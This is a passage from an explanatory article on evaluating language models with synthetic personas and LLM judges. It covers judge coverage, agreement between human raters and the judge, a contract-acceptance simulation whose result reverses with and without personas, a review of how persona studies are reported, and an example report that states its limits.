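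The judges covered only 11 of the 32 combinations of judge and tested model, because the main judge scored all eight models but the other three scored only Qwen3.5-397B. This gap matters because an effect's direction can differ between models. All four judges found that a persona made Qwen3.5-397B add more unsupported specifics, but the main judge found that a persona made GPT-5.4 add slightly fewer, a statistically significant effect. In the Qwen models, the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for response length, so they describe it as a side effect of longer answers.

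A human check also limited how precisely the paper states each claim. Three people scored 100 pairs of responses with the same checklists, without knowing which response had the persona. Their scores for expert depth and procedural fidelity agreed well with the main judge's, so the paper interprets the size of these effects. Agreement was moderate for unsupported specifics and consistency, so the paper interprets only the direction of those effects. The three people agreed poorly with each other on tone and consistency of style, so the paper draws no quantitative conclusions from those scores.

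The firmest finding comes from a program, rather than a judge, that checked whether each response met explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The share of prompts with every constraint met fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. The abstract is less careful about the other effects, stating that personas improved expert depth and procedural fidelity across eight models, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in depth and lost 0.24 points in procedural fidelity. The abstract should state the limits too, since many readers see nothing else.

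### A reversal with two possible causes

Ji and colleagues held the responses fixed, so any change in the effect must come from the judge. Zhu and colleagues found a more dramatic change, but its cause is less clear. They had GPT-5.6 Sol play 400 clients of an Indian accounting firm, each with a different persona, and asked whether the clients would accept various versions of a contract letter. One version revised the liability terms, and another revised the payment terms as well.

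| Condition | Liability terms only | Both terms | Advantage of revising both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With personas | 11.50% | 28.75% | +17.25 points |
| Without personas | 46.25% | 30.75% | −15.50 points |

A firm that relied on the run without personas would choose the other letter. The two advantages differ by 32.75 points, with a 95% interval of 25.0 to 40.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the prompts in the two runs were also structured differently, so Zhu and colleagues don't attribute the reversal to the personas alone. To separate the causes, they would need a run with the same prompt structure and a neutral description in place of each persona.

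The run without personas repeats the same prompt in all 400 requests per letter, so it shows how consistently the model answers as a default client and does not provide a second sample of clients. Two other models that received the personas also preferred the letter with both revisions, which supports the direction of that result.

The acceptance rate depends on the mix of personas. Zhu and colleagues divided the clients evenly among four levels of trust, and none of the 100 most hostile clients accepted the letter with both revisions. The other 300 accepted it 38% of the time. If half the clients had been this hostile, the overall rate would have been about 19% instead of 28.75%. They note that the even split isn't an estimate of the proportions among real clients.

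### What persona studies leave out

Many studies don't say which users their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers that used synthetic personas and appeared at leading AI conferences between 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 27 (43%) targeted an undifferentiated general population. Only 22 (35%) explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative, and 38 (60%) used artificial interactions that were unlikely to resemble real use, such as pasting a survey respondent's traits into the prompt. About a fifth provided no link to supplementary material, and some of the linked repositories contained only a few example personas.

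Batzner and colleagues ask authors to disclose six things:

- the task and the intended use of the personas
- the group of people that the personas represent
- where the personas came from, how the authors built them and which parts a language model wrote
- how well the personas and the interaction reflect real users
- the full set of personas, with the code
- the authors' backgrounds and funding, which might have influenced the design

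None of the 63 papers discussed how the authors' backgrounds might have affected their choices. The review excluded preprints and searched titles and abstracts for the word "persona", so it may have missed work that uses other terms.

These disclosures help readers judge which users a finding might apply to, but not whether it depends on particular personas. Batzner and colleagues note that papers commonly did not compare performance across social groups, but their six recommendations do not include reporting results by persona, so an evaluator could follow all six and still publish only an average.

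A claim can also go beyond its evidence. For data that came from a language model, LLMRagent includes a tool that searches a draft for statements about real populations, such as the share of Americans who support a policy. The tool can add a sentence limiting the claim or stop the software from producing the report.

### A model report

A report on the invented comparison of models A and B could state its limits in a few paragraphs, starting with the results for each scenario family.

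> Each model had 200 independent conversations for each of the six combinations of persona and scenario type, 2,400 in total. In medical scenarios, model A's failure rate was 10 percentage points lower than model B's (95% interval 5 to 15). In legal scenarios, the estimated gap was 0 points (−5 to 5), so either model could be ahead by about 5 points. A's lead was 10 points larger in medicine than in law (3 to 17). The evaluators planned these three comparisons before the test and treat all others as exploratory. A's average lead was 9 points with novices (3 to 15), 5 with experts (−1 to 11) and 1 with sceptical users (−5 to 7). The difference between novices and sceptics was 8 points (−1 to 17), so it is unclear whether the lead depends on the user. With sceptical users in legal scenarios, B's failure rate was 6 points lower than A's (−3 to 15), which is not enough to establish that B is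 better there. With medicine and law weighted equally, A's overall lead was 5 points (1 to 9), but the result for a single field is more relevant to operators who work only in that field. The evaluators wrote the three personas without data on real users, and one LLM judge scored every conversation, so the results do not establish which model would do better with other users, in other fields or under another judge. The full grid, the personas and all prompts accompany the results.
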